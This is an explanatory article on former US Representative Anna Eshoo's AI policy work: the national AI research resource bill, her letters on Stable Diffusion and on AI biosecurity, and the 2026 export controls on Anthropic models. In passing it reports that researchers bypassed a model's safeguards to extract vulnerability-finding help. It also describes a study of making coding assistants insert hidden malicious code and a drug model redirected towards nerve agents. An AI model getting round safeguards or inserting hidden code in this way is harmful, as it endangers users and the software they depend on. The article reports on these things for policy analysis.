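# Anna Eshoo on AI policy: public research resources, AI risks and California's SB 1047

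## Who is Anna Eshoo, and what power did she have over AI policy?

Anna Eshoo is a Democrat who represented part of Silicon Valley in the US House of Representatives from January 1993 to January 2025. Her record on artificial intelligence appears inconsistent. In 2022 she asked the White House to act against the open release of Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. In August 2024 she opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, partly because she expected it to discourage open release.

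Both disputes concern what a developer does with a model after training it. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Under open release (many people say "open source"), the developer publishes the weights so that anyone can download, run and change the model. Other people may improve it, but the developer cannot take the weights back or stop someone from removing the model's safeguards. The alternative is to keep the weights on the company's own servers and sell access.

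Training also takes compute, the processing power needed to train or run AI models. A laptop can run a small model, but training a large one requires thousands of specialised chips working for weeks or months. The biggest training efforts usually produce frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it is far behind now. A technology is dual-use if it serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. The standard example is ammonium nitrate, which is used in both fertiliser and bombs.

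### A Silicon Valley seat

Eshoo spent ten years on the San Mateo County Board of Supervisors before she won her House seat in 1992. She was the first woman and the first Democrat to represent the area, according to *Democrat Anna Eshoo announces retirement after 30 years representing Silicon Valley* (Amiri, 2023). Redistricting changed the district's number twice, but its base stayed in Silicon Valley, around Palo Alto and Mountain View. The district included Stanford University and Google's headquarters.

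When Axios (2023) asked Eshoo for her top AI priority in her last year in Congress, she named the CREATE AI Act, her bill for a shared national computing service for researchers. She said she had worked very closely on it with Stanford's Human-Centered AI institute. A university in her district therefore helped shape a bill from which universities stood to gain, though that does not make it a bad bill.

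Eshoo was close to the technology industry, but that is a poor guide to her individual positions. She told Axios that she had known Eric Schmidt, later Google's chief executive, since before he joined the company, and that she told companies when she disagreed with them. There is some evidence for the second claim, since in 2022 she co-wrote a bill to ban most targeted advertising, which is central to Google's business. In the Axios interview she also called Section 230, the law that gives internet companies legal immunity for their users' posts, a mistake that had allowed "a wild west".

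Her formal power came from the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, which she joined in 1995. The Office of Anna Eshoo's archived page *Committees & Caucuses* lists telecommunications, the internet, biotechnology, bioterrorism and consumer protection among the committee's subjects. Few committees handle more of the subjects an AI law might cover. She was the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of its communications and technology subcommittee for six years from 2011, according to her office's *Telecommunications, Technology & Innovation*. In 2014 she ran to be the top Democrat on the full committee and lost to Frank Pallone of New Jersey. In January 2019 the committee's Democrats elected her chair of the health subcommittee, the first woman in that post, according to the USA2 Summit's *The Honorable Anna G. Eshoo*.

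The health post fit an older interest of hers. After the September 11 and anthrax attacks of 2001, she helped create the main federal law on preparing for pandemics and biological attacks, and in 2018 she co-founded a caucus on biodefense. Her later bill on AI and biological threats grew out of this work at least as much as out of her ties to Silicon Valley.

Republicans won the House in November 2022, the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Eshoo went from chair to ranking member in January 2023, just as her colleagues began to take AI seriously, and she spent the two busiest years of her AI work in the minority.

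Eshoo announced in November 2023 that she would not run again, and left office on 3 January 2025. That September she joined the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2025), a private panel that advises on defence against biological threats. She also sits on the board of the National Democratic Institute, which promotes democracy abroad, according to NDI's *Anna Eshoo*. She appears to have made no widely reported statement on AI since leaving Congress, so her views on later events, including the much stronger models of 2025 and 2026, are unknown.

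### The AI Caucus

Eshoo's best-known AI title was co-chair of the Congressional AI Caucus, a voluntary group of members interested in AI. A caucus can invite speakers, send letters and gather supporters for a bill, but it cannot amend, approve or block one. A committee can do all three for bills within its remit, and can also issue subpoenas, which compel a company to testify or hand over documents.

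Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, and John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, formed the AI Caucus in the 2017–2018 Congress, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Caucus Co-Chairs*. Eshoo first joined its leadership as a vice chair, alongside Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican. She became co-chair in January 2023, according to TIME's *Anna Eshoo*, and served with McCaul. Their vice chairs were Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had worked as a computer engineer and video game developer.

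The Congressional AI Caucus gives its purpose as informing policymakers about the technological, economic and social effects of AI, and ensuring that rapid innovation benefits Americans "as fully as possible". This wording leans towards promotion and includes nothing about preventing harm. The caucus held briefings for members and their staff, with Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, speaking in January 2023 and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, in May. Eshoo told TIME that she wanted them there because she had not come to Congress from an AI job and thought that members who did not understand the technology could not judge a bill about it. Both guests led companies that any serious AI law would regulate. The caucus says that it also draws on academia and government.

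The caucus came closest to real influence when its members sponsored bills together. A Democrat in a Republican House needs Republican partners to move a bill, and the caucus supplied them. Few AI bills in 2023 had backing as balanced between the parties as the CREATE AI Act. The caucus's four leaders, two from each party, introduced it together that July, and two Democrats and two Republicans introduced a matching bill in the Senate, as Barnabi reported in *AI Caucus introduces legislation to ‘spur groundbreaking scientific research’*.

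### The 2024 task force

In February 2024 House Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries set up a second body, the bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence. Members join a caucus by choice, but Johnson and Jeffries each picked twelve members for the task force, mostly from committees with jurisdiction over AI. Obernolte chaired it, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a degree in computer science, was co-chair. Eshoo was one of Jeffries's twelve, according to the Office of Hakeem Jeffries, in *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024). Like the caucus, the task force could not pass laws. Its job was to write a report that the committees might use.

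The leaders received that report on 17 December 2024, less than three weeks before Eshoo left office. It contains 66 findings and 89 recommendations, and is cautious about how to divide responsibility between the federal government and the states. Federal law can override state law, which is called federal preemption. Congress can set a floor, a minimum standard that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which forbids states from going further. The task force noted that preemption could take either form but did not choose one. Its recommendation, as summarised by the law firm DLA Piper (2024), was to "study applicable AI regulations across sectors".

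Eshoo did not always take the same side on how much room federal law should leave the states. On privacy, she wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. She and Zoe Lofgren, a fellow Democrat from Silicon Valley, wrote a federal privacy bill on that principle, and she refused to support the House's rival bill because it would have overridden California's own law. On AI safety, she took the opposite position. In August 2024, she and Lofgren wrote to the speaker of the California State Assembly that states should defer to Congress on the subjects of SB 1047 (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They cited Eshoo's place on the task force, and its meetings with dozens of experts, as part of their authority to speak. The task force's own report, four months later, did not go nearly as far as the letter, and it offered no federal safety law for the states to defer to.

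Congress had still not settled the matter more than a year later. In 2025 supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws tried and failed to add it to a budget bill. Obernolte said in February 2026 that the proposal had been "very misunderstood" and that the federal government still needed to "go first" (Route Fifty, *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says*, 2026).

### How a House bill becomes law

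A member who introduces a bill is its sponsor, and members who sign on in support are cosponsors. The Speaker refers the bill to one or more committees that cover its subject. A committee may hold a hearing and may then hold a markup, a meeting where members propose changes and vote on whether to send the bill to the full House. House leaders decide whether the bill gets a vote there. If it passes, the Senate must approve the same text before the president signs or vetoes it. A two-thirds vote in each chamber overrides a veto.

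Most bills never get out of committee. Members introduce more than ten thousand bills in a typical two-year Congress, and only a few hundred become law. A committee doesn't have to act on a bill, so a bill can die without a vote. The committee's chair, who always comes from the majority party, largely decides which bills to take up. Unfinished bills lapse when the Congress ends, and a sponsor who wants to try again must introduce a new one.

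Eshoo's bill on AI and biosecurity, H.R. 4704, went to committee on 18 July 2023, the day she introduced it, and LegiPlex's legislative tracker, *Anna Eshoo 2023-2024 Regular Session*, lists no further step. Bioterrorism was within her own committee's remit, and she was the ranking member, or top Democrat, on its health subcommittee, but a ranking member cannot put a bill on the agenda. Her February 2024 bill on AI's environmental effects made similarly little progress.

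The CREATE AI Act got further, clearing the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, which handles much of the federal government's research policy. Eshoo had once sat on that committee but no longer did, so she had no vote when it took up her bill in September 2024. The chair, Frank Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican, included it in a markup of nine bills and presented it, in *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas at Full Committee Markup*, as the work of Eshoo and McCaul. The committee advanced the bill on 11 September, according to *Anna Eshoo*, a profile by the American Institute of Physics. The Congress had less than four months left, and the full House never voted on the bill. Because it never became law, it did not create the research service, although *Eshoo's Legacy*, a tribute by the Congressional App Challenge on her retirement, credits it with having "established" the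 service.

A member whose bill is stuck can also try to have its text added to a bill so important that Congress can be counted on to pass it, above all the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the armed forces every year. The text can be added by an amendment or in negotiations between the House and the Senate, and it can then become law even if the original bill never passes. Eshoo told her constituents that more than 60 bills she had introduced had been signed into law, and many of them were probably passed this way. The method does not always work, as the supporters of the 2025 moratorium found. It also makes it harder to tell who deserves credit. The App Challenge tribute says that Eshoo secured a pilot for a national data service in the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on semiconductors and research, but Beyer has described the same pilot as his own achievement.

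Her clearest successes on AI came by this route, while Democrats still held the House. The defence act for the 2021 fiscal year included the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which Lofgren and Eshoo say they helped to write. They say it led to the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk management framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The defence act also included a short 2020 bill of Eshoo's that set up an expert group to plan a national research resource for AI. The group published its plan in January 2023, and Eshoo tried to get the resource built through the CREATE AI Act.

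## How was the public AI research resource meant to work, and what became of it?

Eshoo proposed the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), through which the federal government would give university researchers some of the compute and data that large technology companies already have. A university laboratory may own a few dozen of the chips that AI work needs, while a large company has many thousands, along with datasets it does not share. A professor with a good idea for testing a large model may therefore be unable to try it. The NAIRR Task Force, the expert group that planned the resource, warned in *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) that this gap was growing and could "limit and adversely skew" American research.

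In a statement that ExecutiveGov carried, Eshoo called wider access "crucial to maintain American leadership in frontier AI". Her 2023 bill, the CREATE AI Act, was also meant to advance "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" AI. That wording comes from the first stated purpose in the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2024), which LegiScan's *US SB2714* lists as the same bill as hers.

The argument is roughly that companies want to sell the models they test, so it helps if people with nothing to sell can check the results, and those people need compute. The NAIRR Task Force named auditing, testing and AI safety among the fields that would gain from a public resource. It also thought the narrow range of people working in AI contributed to the biases in AI systems.

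This argument is plausible but incomplete, because the chips that test one model for flaws can also train a stronger one. Most researchers with free computing time will work on whatever interests them, which may be crop disease or protein folding. Wider access makes AI safer only if a good share of the computing time goes to safety work, or if that work is unusually valuable. Eshoo's bill was meant to address this by steering computing time towards certain projects, but later versions dropped that provision.

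### From a planning group to a bill

Eshoo began with a bill that provided only for planning the resource, which she introduced in June 2020 with Anthony Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican, and Mikie Sherrill, a New Jersey Democrat. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020* (2020), or H.R. 7096, would have required the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, to set up a group of 12 experts, with four each from government, universities and private organisations. The group would decide whether a national resource was feasible and advisable, and draw up a plan for it. The bill died in committee, but Congress created the group anyway through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020.

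This task force, a different body from the House task force of 2024, started work in June 2021. It held 11 public meetings, heard from 65 experts and took 18 months, about twice as long as Eshoo's bill had allowed. In January 2023 it asked for $2.6 billion over six years, including $2.25 billion for compute, data and other resources. It assumed that each set of resources would last six years and that NAIRR would need a new set every two years to stay up to date, so it planned three rounds of $750 million. An organisation to run the service would cost another $55 million to $65 million a year, and outside evaluation $5 million a year.

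Eshoo introduced the CREATE AI Act, H.R. 5077, six months later, on 28 July 2023, and it eventually had 68 cosponsors, according to BillTrack50's *US HR5077*. The bill's first backers were evenly split between the parties, but only 12 of the 68 cosponsors were Republicans.

### What the CREATE AI Act would have set up

The director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would have chaired a steering subcommittee of federal agencies that approved NAIRR's operating plan, requested its budget and measured its performance at least once a year. An office at NSF, with at least three full-time staff, would have overseen the daily work. It would have held a competition to choose a non-governmental operator, and could have replaced the operator if it did badly. The task force wanted agencies, universities and companies to supply computers, rather than have the operator own them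 all. The operator would run a website where researchers could find and request them.

Researchers, teachers and students in the United States could use NAIRR if they belonged to a university, a non-profit organisation, a federal agency or a federally funded research centre. Small businesses qualified if they had already received federal funding. Large technology companies could be suppliers but not users. The bill excluded anyone working for the governments of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

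Users would get compute from both publicly funded machines and commercial clouds. They could also use an application programming interface to send questions to AI models and receive answers without holding the models' weights. NAIRR would offer training for people new to the field, access to testbeds (controlled settings for measuring how well a system performs), and datasets, possibly including federal statistics. All of this depended on funding from Congress, and the bill didn't specify an amount.

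The safety argument for the bill rested mostly on its rules for allocating compute. The bill required NAIRR's managers to reserve a "significant percentage" of each year's compute for projects mainly about privacy, ethics, civil rights, safety, security or the trustworthiness of AI, and to give those projects priority when demand exceeded supply. But it did not define "significant", and its list of favoured topics also included any other topic that showed a project to be in the public interest. A cancer study could qualify, so NAIRR could have met the requirement in full while doing little for AI safety.

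The bill also required NAIRR's managers to set up reviews of applications and audits of research, covering privacy, ethics, civil rights, safety and security. Employees and members of the public could anonymously report breaches of the rules on scientific integrity. The bill left the standards to the managers. It did not limit how capable a model users could train, or require safety tests before they published one.

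A real project at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette suggests how an application might have gone. Researchers there studied AI coding assistants, which write software from a user's instructions. They built a tool called MalInstructCoder to test whether an attacker could make an assistant insert hidden malicious code while its work still looked normal, and found this was a real risk, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*.

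Under the CREATE AI Act, this team would have qualified through its university. It would have described the project on the NAIRR website and requested computing time. Reviewers would then have assessed the project's ethics, safety and security, which would have raised questions because criminals could also use a method for corrupting a coding assistant. If too many teams had applied, the project's focus on security would have given it priority. The team would have accepted NAIRR's security rules and had access to training. Computing time would have been free up to a set allowance, though the operator could have charged for anything beyond that, and auditors could have examined the work later. The team actually got its computing time from a pilot that NSF ran without waiting for the bill to pass.

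### The pilot

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave NSF 90 days to launch a pilot, and NSF opened it in January 2024. President Trump revoked the order a year later, but the pilot continued. By its second anniversary it had 13 other federal agencies and 28 private contributors, and had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, by NSF's count. In September 2026 NSF reported over 800 research projects. The San Diego Supercomputer Center counted about 900 teams and educators (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*).

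The size of the unmet demand is harder to establish. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* reported "tremendous demand" when NSF had made just over 150 awards, but we cannot tell from that phrase how many good projects went without resources.

The pilot gives the safety argument some support. Of the five projects that NSF highlighted at two years, two bear on safety. They are the Louisiana study and Northeastern University's National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets researchers examine the internal computations of large language models. The other three concern farm pests, radiotherapy for cervical cancer, and how well AI systems untie knots. NSF picked these five for publicity, so they are weak evidence of the overall mix, but they do show that some academics will use public compute to look for weaknesses in AI systems.

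### The bill after Eshoo's version

The House Science Committee took up H.R. 5077 in September 2024. Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, offered a rewritten text, the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 5077* (2024). It authorised $430 million a year for six years, or $2.58 billion, almost exactly what the task force had requested. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate law. Lofgren's text also weakened the safety provisions. It allowed NAIRR's managers to favour safety projects, where Eshoo's bill had required them to, and removed the reserved share of compute. NSF would create the full service only if it judged the pilot a success.

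The committee approved an amended version of H.R. 5077 by voice vote, but the bill went no further. A Senate committee also approved the companion bill, but did not formally report it until 17 December 2024, little more than two weeks before the Congress ended.

Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer, two of Eshoo's partners on the original bill, introduced a new one in March 2025, after she had left office. The U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025), or H.R. 2385, kept most of her bill's structure and the reserved share of compute. It removed civil rights from the review of applications and dropped the aim of reaching groups historically underrepresented in science, probably to suit a Republican Congress. It also removed "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" from the statement of purpose and let NAIRR accept private gifts of cash, services and property.

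The 2026 versions are much less detailed. In April, Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026), or S. 4441, with the same three partners as in 2023. It would require NSF to establish NAIRR within a year, but it lets NSF decide how to choose among applicants. In June the House committee replaced the text of H.R. 2385. The draft posted beforehand, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), again allowed NAIRR to go ahead only if NSF judged the pilot a success. It directed NSF to check NAIRR's resources for safety and ethical concerns under a later section of the bill, but that section no longer contained any such rules.

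| Version | Money | Priority for safety and public-interest projects | Review of applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eshoo's bill, July 2023 | No sum | Required, with a reserved share of compute | Privacy, ethics, civil rights, safety, security |
| Lofgren's text, September 2024 | $430 million a year authorised | Optional, with no reserved share | Much the same as in 2023 |
| Obernolte–Beyer bill, March 2025 | No sum; private gifts allowed | Required, with a reserved share of compute | Privacy, ethics, safety, security |
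| Senate bill, April 2026 | No sum | None | An application process, with no safety or ethics criteria |
| House committee draft, June 2026 | No sum | None | None |

The committee approved H.R. 2385, with amendments, by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026. The bill commits no money, which makes the unanimous vote less surprising. LegiScan's *US HB2385* still listed that vote as the last action in early September, and there appears to have been no floor vote since.

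### The operations centre and the money

NSF meanwhile went ahead on its own authority. Congress had still not authorised a full-scale NAIRR when NSF invited bids for an operations centre, a year before announcing it (FedScoop, *NSF announces up to $35 million*). NSF announced the NAIRR Operations Center on 1 September 2026. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. According to Government Executive (2026), the pilot had been due to expire in January 2026 and is now becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure. The centre will operate a single national website, coordinate the suppliers, train users and take over from the pilot. These duties are close to those the task force designed for NAIRR's operator.

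The centre's budget is much smaller than the one the task force proposed. Its award is $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, and pays for coordination, not compute. GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of NSF's call for bids, notes that the award will not support research or the purchase of infrastructure. The fairer comparison is therefore with the $55 million to $65 million a year that the task force wanted for the operator alone, and the centre gets roughly an eighth of that. The task force's total budget was $2.6 billion over six years, or about $433 million a year, which is more than 60 times the centre's annual award.

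The compute comes from other budgets, and these are hard to add up. NSF gave about $4 million to keep Bridges-2, a supercomputer in Pittsburgh that serves NAIRR users among others, running for two more years, according to its operator, PSC. Several newer programmes support NAIRR less directly:

- NSF has announced $100 million for state and regional AI computing hubs. (California's SB 1047 would have planned a public cluster of its own, CalCompute.)
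- In July 2026 NSF awarded $83 million for data systems that researchers can use alongside NAIRR, according to CHTC (2026).
- NSF put $75 million, and the chipmaker NVIDIA $77 million, into a project to build fully open AI models for science.

These sums cover different periods, and much of the money would serve researchers who never use NAIRR, so a rough ceiling on NAIRR spending is more informative. The NSF office responsible for shared research computing spent $249 million on all its programmes in the 2025 fiscal year, according to NSF (2026). That is less than 60 per cent of what the task force wanted for NAIRR alone. The figure excludes other agencies, private donors and a large new computing facility in Texas, which NSF pays for from its construction account. Even so, the government is very probably spending much less on NAIRR than the task force recommended.

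### Objections to the idea

The obvious objection to NAIRR is its cost, which would exceed $2.6 billion because the government would have to keep replacing ageing computers for as long as it wanted the resource to be useful. Supporters can reply that sharing machines is cheaper than having every university buy its own, and that $433 million is small next to the tens of billions of dollars each of the largest cloud companies spends on data centres every year. But no plausible federal budget will close that gap, so the case for NAIRR has to rest on what researchers can do with a modest amount of compute.

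Nextgov/FCW's *New bill would codify an AI resource piloted under Biden* (2025) described Obernolte and Beyer's provision for private gifts as a way to relieve the burden of funding. But gifts are unreliable. In September 2025 the NAIRR Pilot (2025) listed six cloud providers and marked three of them, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and NVIDIA's DGX Cloud, as "On Pause". A 2026 presentation by the NAIRR Pilot still listed the same three as on pause. Neither list gives reasons. A doctoral student cannot plan a four-year project around a supplier that may stop. Safety researchers face a subtler problem. Anthropic and OpenAI are among the companies that give the pilot access to models, so a researcher who wants to publish something embarrassing about a model may depend on its maker for access.

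The pilot is partly protected if donors withdraw, because it also relies on publicly funded supercomputers and new companies have joined, including the cloud provider Voltage Park, as NSF announced. A service with its own budget could buy compute as an ordinary customer and would have no obligation to its suppliers beyond payment.

Another complaint is that NAIRR would also make those suppliers richer. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 5077, the Create AI Act* (2023) lists Google, IBM, OpenAI and a technology trade association among the endorsers of Eshoo's bill. Cloud companies would sell to NAIRR, and students who learned on one company's system might keep using it in their jobs. These are fair reasons to insist on competitive purchasing and publicly owned machines, but weak reasons to reject NAIRR, since nearly any way of giving academics more compute involves buying chips or cloud time.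 The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for strict rules on frontier models, also endorsed the bill.

The most serious doubt, at least for the safety argument, is whether NAIRR can provide enough compute to study frontier models. *The NAIRR Pilot*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave an early estimate that the pilot's computing capacity was equal to roughly 5,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, and that its total computing time was about 3.2 trillion trillion operations. That was probably enough to train GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, once. It was not enough to train GPT-4, and the pilot had to divide it among many projects. The capacity has changed since then, but frontier models have also grown.

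Much safety research does not require training a frontier model. The Louisiana team looked for weaknesses in coding assistants, and the Northeastern project examines models that already exist. Work like this needs far less compute, so even a small NAIRR can support a lot of it, but it does require access to the models. Researchers can test how a model behaves through an interface, but they need the weights to examine its internal computations. They can download the weights if the developer has released them openly. Otherwise they need the developer's agreement, which no version of the CREATE AI Act would have required a developer to give.

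## Which dangers from AI did she want the federal government to act on?

Open release gives a model's weights to everyone, not only to the safety researchers who need them. Eshoo's best-known complaint about AI was about such a release. On 22 August 2022 the London company Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion. Georgetown's CSET noted that people could run it at home on fairly cheap hardware. Four weeks later Eshoo wrote to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Alondra Nelson, the acting head of the White House science office, urging them to act on this "unsafe release" and others like it.

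### The Stable Diffusion letter

In the letter, which Vote Smart has archived in full, she wrote that users of the model had already posted generated pictures of violently beaten Asian women in online chat rooms. Several threads on 4chan, an anonymous message board, collected pornography made with the model, some of it showing real people. She also thought it "both plausible and probable" that people had made pornographic images of real children, but nobody can count the pictures a model produces on private computers.

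She contrasted Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 2, an image model that OpenAI ran on its own servers, where it could refuse requests for propaganda, pornography or violence. Stability AI had no such control once users had the weights. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, had told users to make offensive pictures on their own graphics chips after the release, and had said which chips would work. This is the letter's most damaging detail, because it makes it hard to believe that the misuse surprised the company.

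Eshoo exaggerated when she wrote that Stability AI had taken no discernible steps against misuse before the release, since she mentioned in the same letter licence terms that did not allow illegal content and a filter for offensive images. She argued more convincingly that neither would stop a determined user. Anyone could bypass the filter's code, and a licence mainly deters people who expect someone to enforce it.

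She also compared AI models with nuclear information and materials, which can lead to energy or to "horrible atrocities". Both can be used for good or harm, but the comparison doesn't extend much further. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and can be tracked, while anyone can copy a file of model weights for almost nothing. The harms also differ in scale, since a fake pornographic picture can do lasting damage to the person in it but cannot destroy a city.

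Eshoo mainly asked the White House to consider export controls, which require companies to get a licence from the Commerce Department before sending certain dual-use goods, software or technical data abroad. She asked officials to investigate whether they could apply these controls to unsafe AI models, and to tell her office if they needed more legal powers. She did not propose a general ban on open release.

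Export controls were poorly suited to the harms she described. They govern what leaves the country or reaches foreigners, but an American can use a model to abuse another American without anything crossing a border. The rules also exempt software already in wide circulation, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, so they tend not to cover a model after a successful open release. By the time Eshoo wrote, people had been downloading the weights for four weeks. At best, the White House could have required a licence before the next release. Even an earlier rule might have missed this one, because version 1.0 was released by a research team at LMU Munich, a German university, according to a later statement from Stability AI.

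Eshoo said in the same letter that she favoured "democratizing access to AI", and pointed to her bill to plan NAIRR. The two positions are compatible, because NAIRR would give access to identified researchers under a set of rules, whereas an open release gives it to anyone, permanently. She did not address what safety researchers would lose if developers stopped publishing weights.

### The case for open release

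Ryan Khurana, who worked for a generative AI company, criticized the letter in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022). He argued that every general-purpose tool has bad uses, and that the law should punish the person who misuses the tool instead of restricting it in advance. Nobody holds Photoshop's maker responsible for a forged photograph. He also pointed out that developers had built many new products on Stable Diffusion in less than two months, and that the same technology could help detect illegal images.

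Punishing misuse afterwards works only if the police can find the culprit, which is difficult when someone makes a picture at home and posts it anonymously. It also comes too late for the victim. The comparison with Photoshop ignores that a convincing forgery used to take skill and time, while a model can produce hundreds in an afternoon. Khurana was right, though, that a rule strict enough to stop the abuse would also have stopped much harmless work. His prediction that computing power would soon no longer determine who leads in AI now looks wrong.

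Stability AI (2023) made a fuller case for open models in a submission to a Senate subcommittee the following May, though not in reply to Eshoo. The company argued that outsiders can check an open model for flaws, while users of a closed one have to trust its developer. It also argued that a bank or hospital can adapt an open model without giving confidential data to another company, and that small firms can compete without training a model from scratch. Stability AI added that AI has no single "gatekeeper", because cloud companies, app developers and social media platforms can all act against misuse.

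The company's favourite comparison was Linux, the open-source operating system that runs many of the world's servers. The comparison supports the argument about security flaws, because when someone finds a flaw in Linux, the people who run it want the repair and install it. But someone who uses an image model to make abusive pictures doesn't want a better filter, and the developer can't force them to install one. Openness therefore does more to fix accidental faults than to prevent deliberate misuse, which Eshoo's letter was almost entirely about.

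Later versions of Stable Diffusion support both sides. *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint* (Meyer, 2022) reported that version 2.0, released in November 2022, made it harder to produce pornography or pictures of celebrities. Mostaque told users that the company had to block either pictures of children or pornography, because a model that could make both was likely to lead to disaster. Stability AI chose to remove pornographic material from the training data. Evidently a developer could do something useful before release, as Eshoo had said. But the change did not affect copies already in circulation. In September 2024 David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee, complained to a Senate subcommittee that companies such as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had still not taken down versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, according to Axios (2024).

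The White House appears to have taken no action against Stability AI. In 2024, according to Meyer and Tsang's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*, a federal report on open models recommended collecting more evidence before restricting any of them, but did not rule out restrictions. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the export control list, but not those of openly released models. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May.

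### Export controls in 2026

The first publicly known use of export controls against a particular frontier model came in June 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Amazon researchers then bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it suspended access for everyone.

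The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same vulnerabilities. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later said that Anthropic had refused to withdraw the model and was under export controls within two hours (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the flaw minor, but outsiders can test its claim about weaker models.

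The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, by the company's count. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing.

Sam Liccardo, the Democrat who now holds Eshoo's seat, wrote to the commerce secretary on 18 June with Jay Obernolte, Ted Lieu and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, to ask what law allowed the order. In the letter, published by Rep. Sam Liccardo's office (2026), they also asked what evidence the department had, whether it had first asked Anthropic to pause voluntarily, and whether unrestricted models with open weights could do the same things. Less than four years earlier, Eshoo had asked the White House whether it needed more authority to control AI models.

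The department relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but applied its order to almost every foreigner in the world. It also had to treat using a model as an export, although a person who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the weights or the code. The Harvard Law Review essay called it "a considerable stretch" to say that this releases the technology to the user. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the department often sends private orders of this kind to chip companies, but called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

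Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, defended the order at a House hearing in July. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and did not need review by other departments, according to S&P Global (2026). Members of both parties objected to regulation by private letter. The administration has not given up the idea, and in October Michael called export controls an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line.

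The episode shows that export controls can stop a company from offering a model, at least for a few weeks. But they worked because Anthropic held the weights and could switch the service off. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that open-weight models have so far escaped such restrictions, since nobody can contain them after publication. So the government has used the tool Eshoo suggested on the kind of release she preferred, rather than on the open-weight releases she complained about. If that continues, it could give some developers a reason to publish their weights.

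### Biological threats

Eshoo sent the same two White House offices a second letter on 18 October 2022, this time about biology. She warned that people could easily redirect models built to find new drugs towards designing lethal molecules, according to DataGuidance's *Congresswoman Eshoo sends letter to the NSA and OSTP on AI*. Earlier that year, a team at the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had shown how this might happen. A drug-discovery model normally marks down candidate molecules that are likely to be toxic. The team reversed this penalty, and in under six hours the model generated 40,000 molecules, including known nerve agents. The team did not make any of the molecules, which would have been much harder than generating the list.

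Nine months later Eshoo introduced H.R. 4704, the Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act. Its cosponsors included Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the same text in the Senate.

The bill was barely a page long. It would have required the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response to assess whether advances in AI, such as open-source models and large language models, could help people develop new pathogens or biological or chemical weapons, whether on purpose or by accident. The assistant secretary, who runs the part of the federal health department that plans for pandemics and attacks, would also have had to carry out "strategic initiatives or activities" to address the problem.

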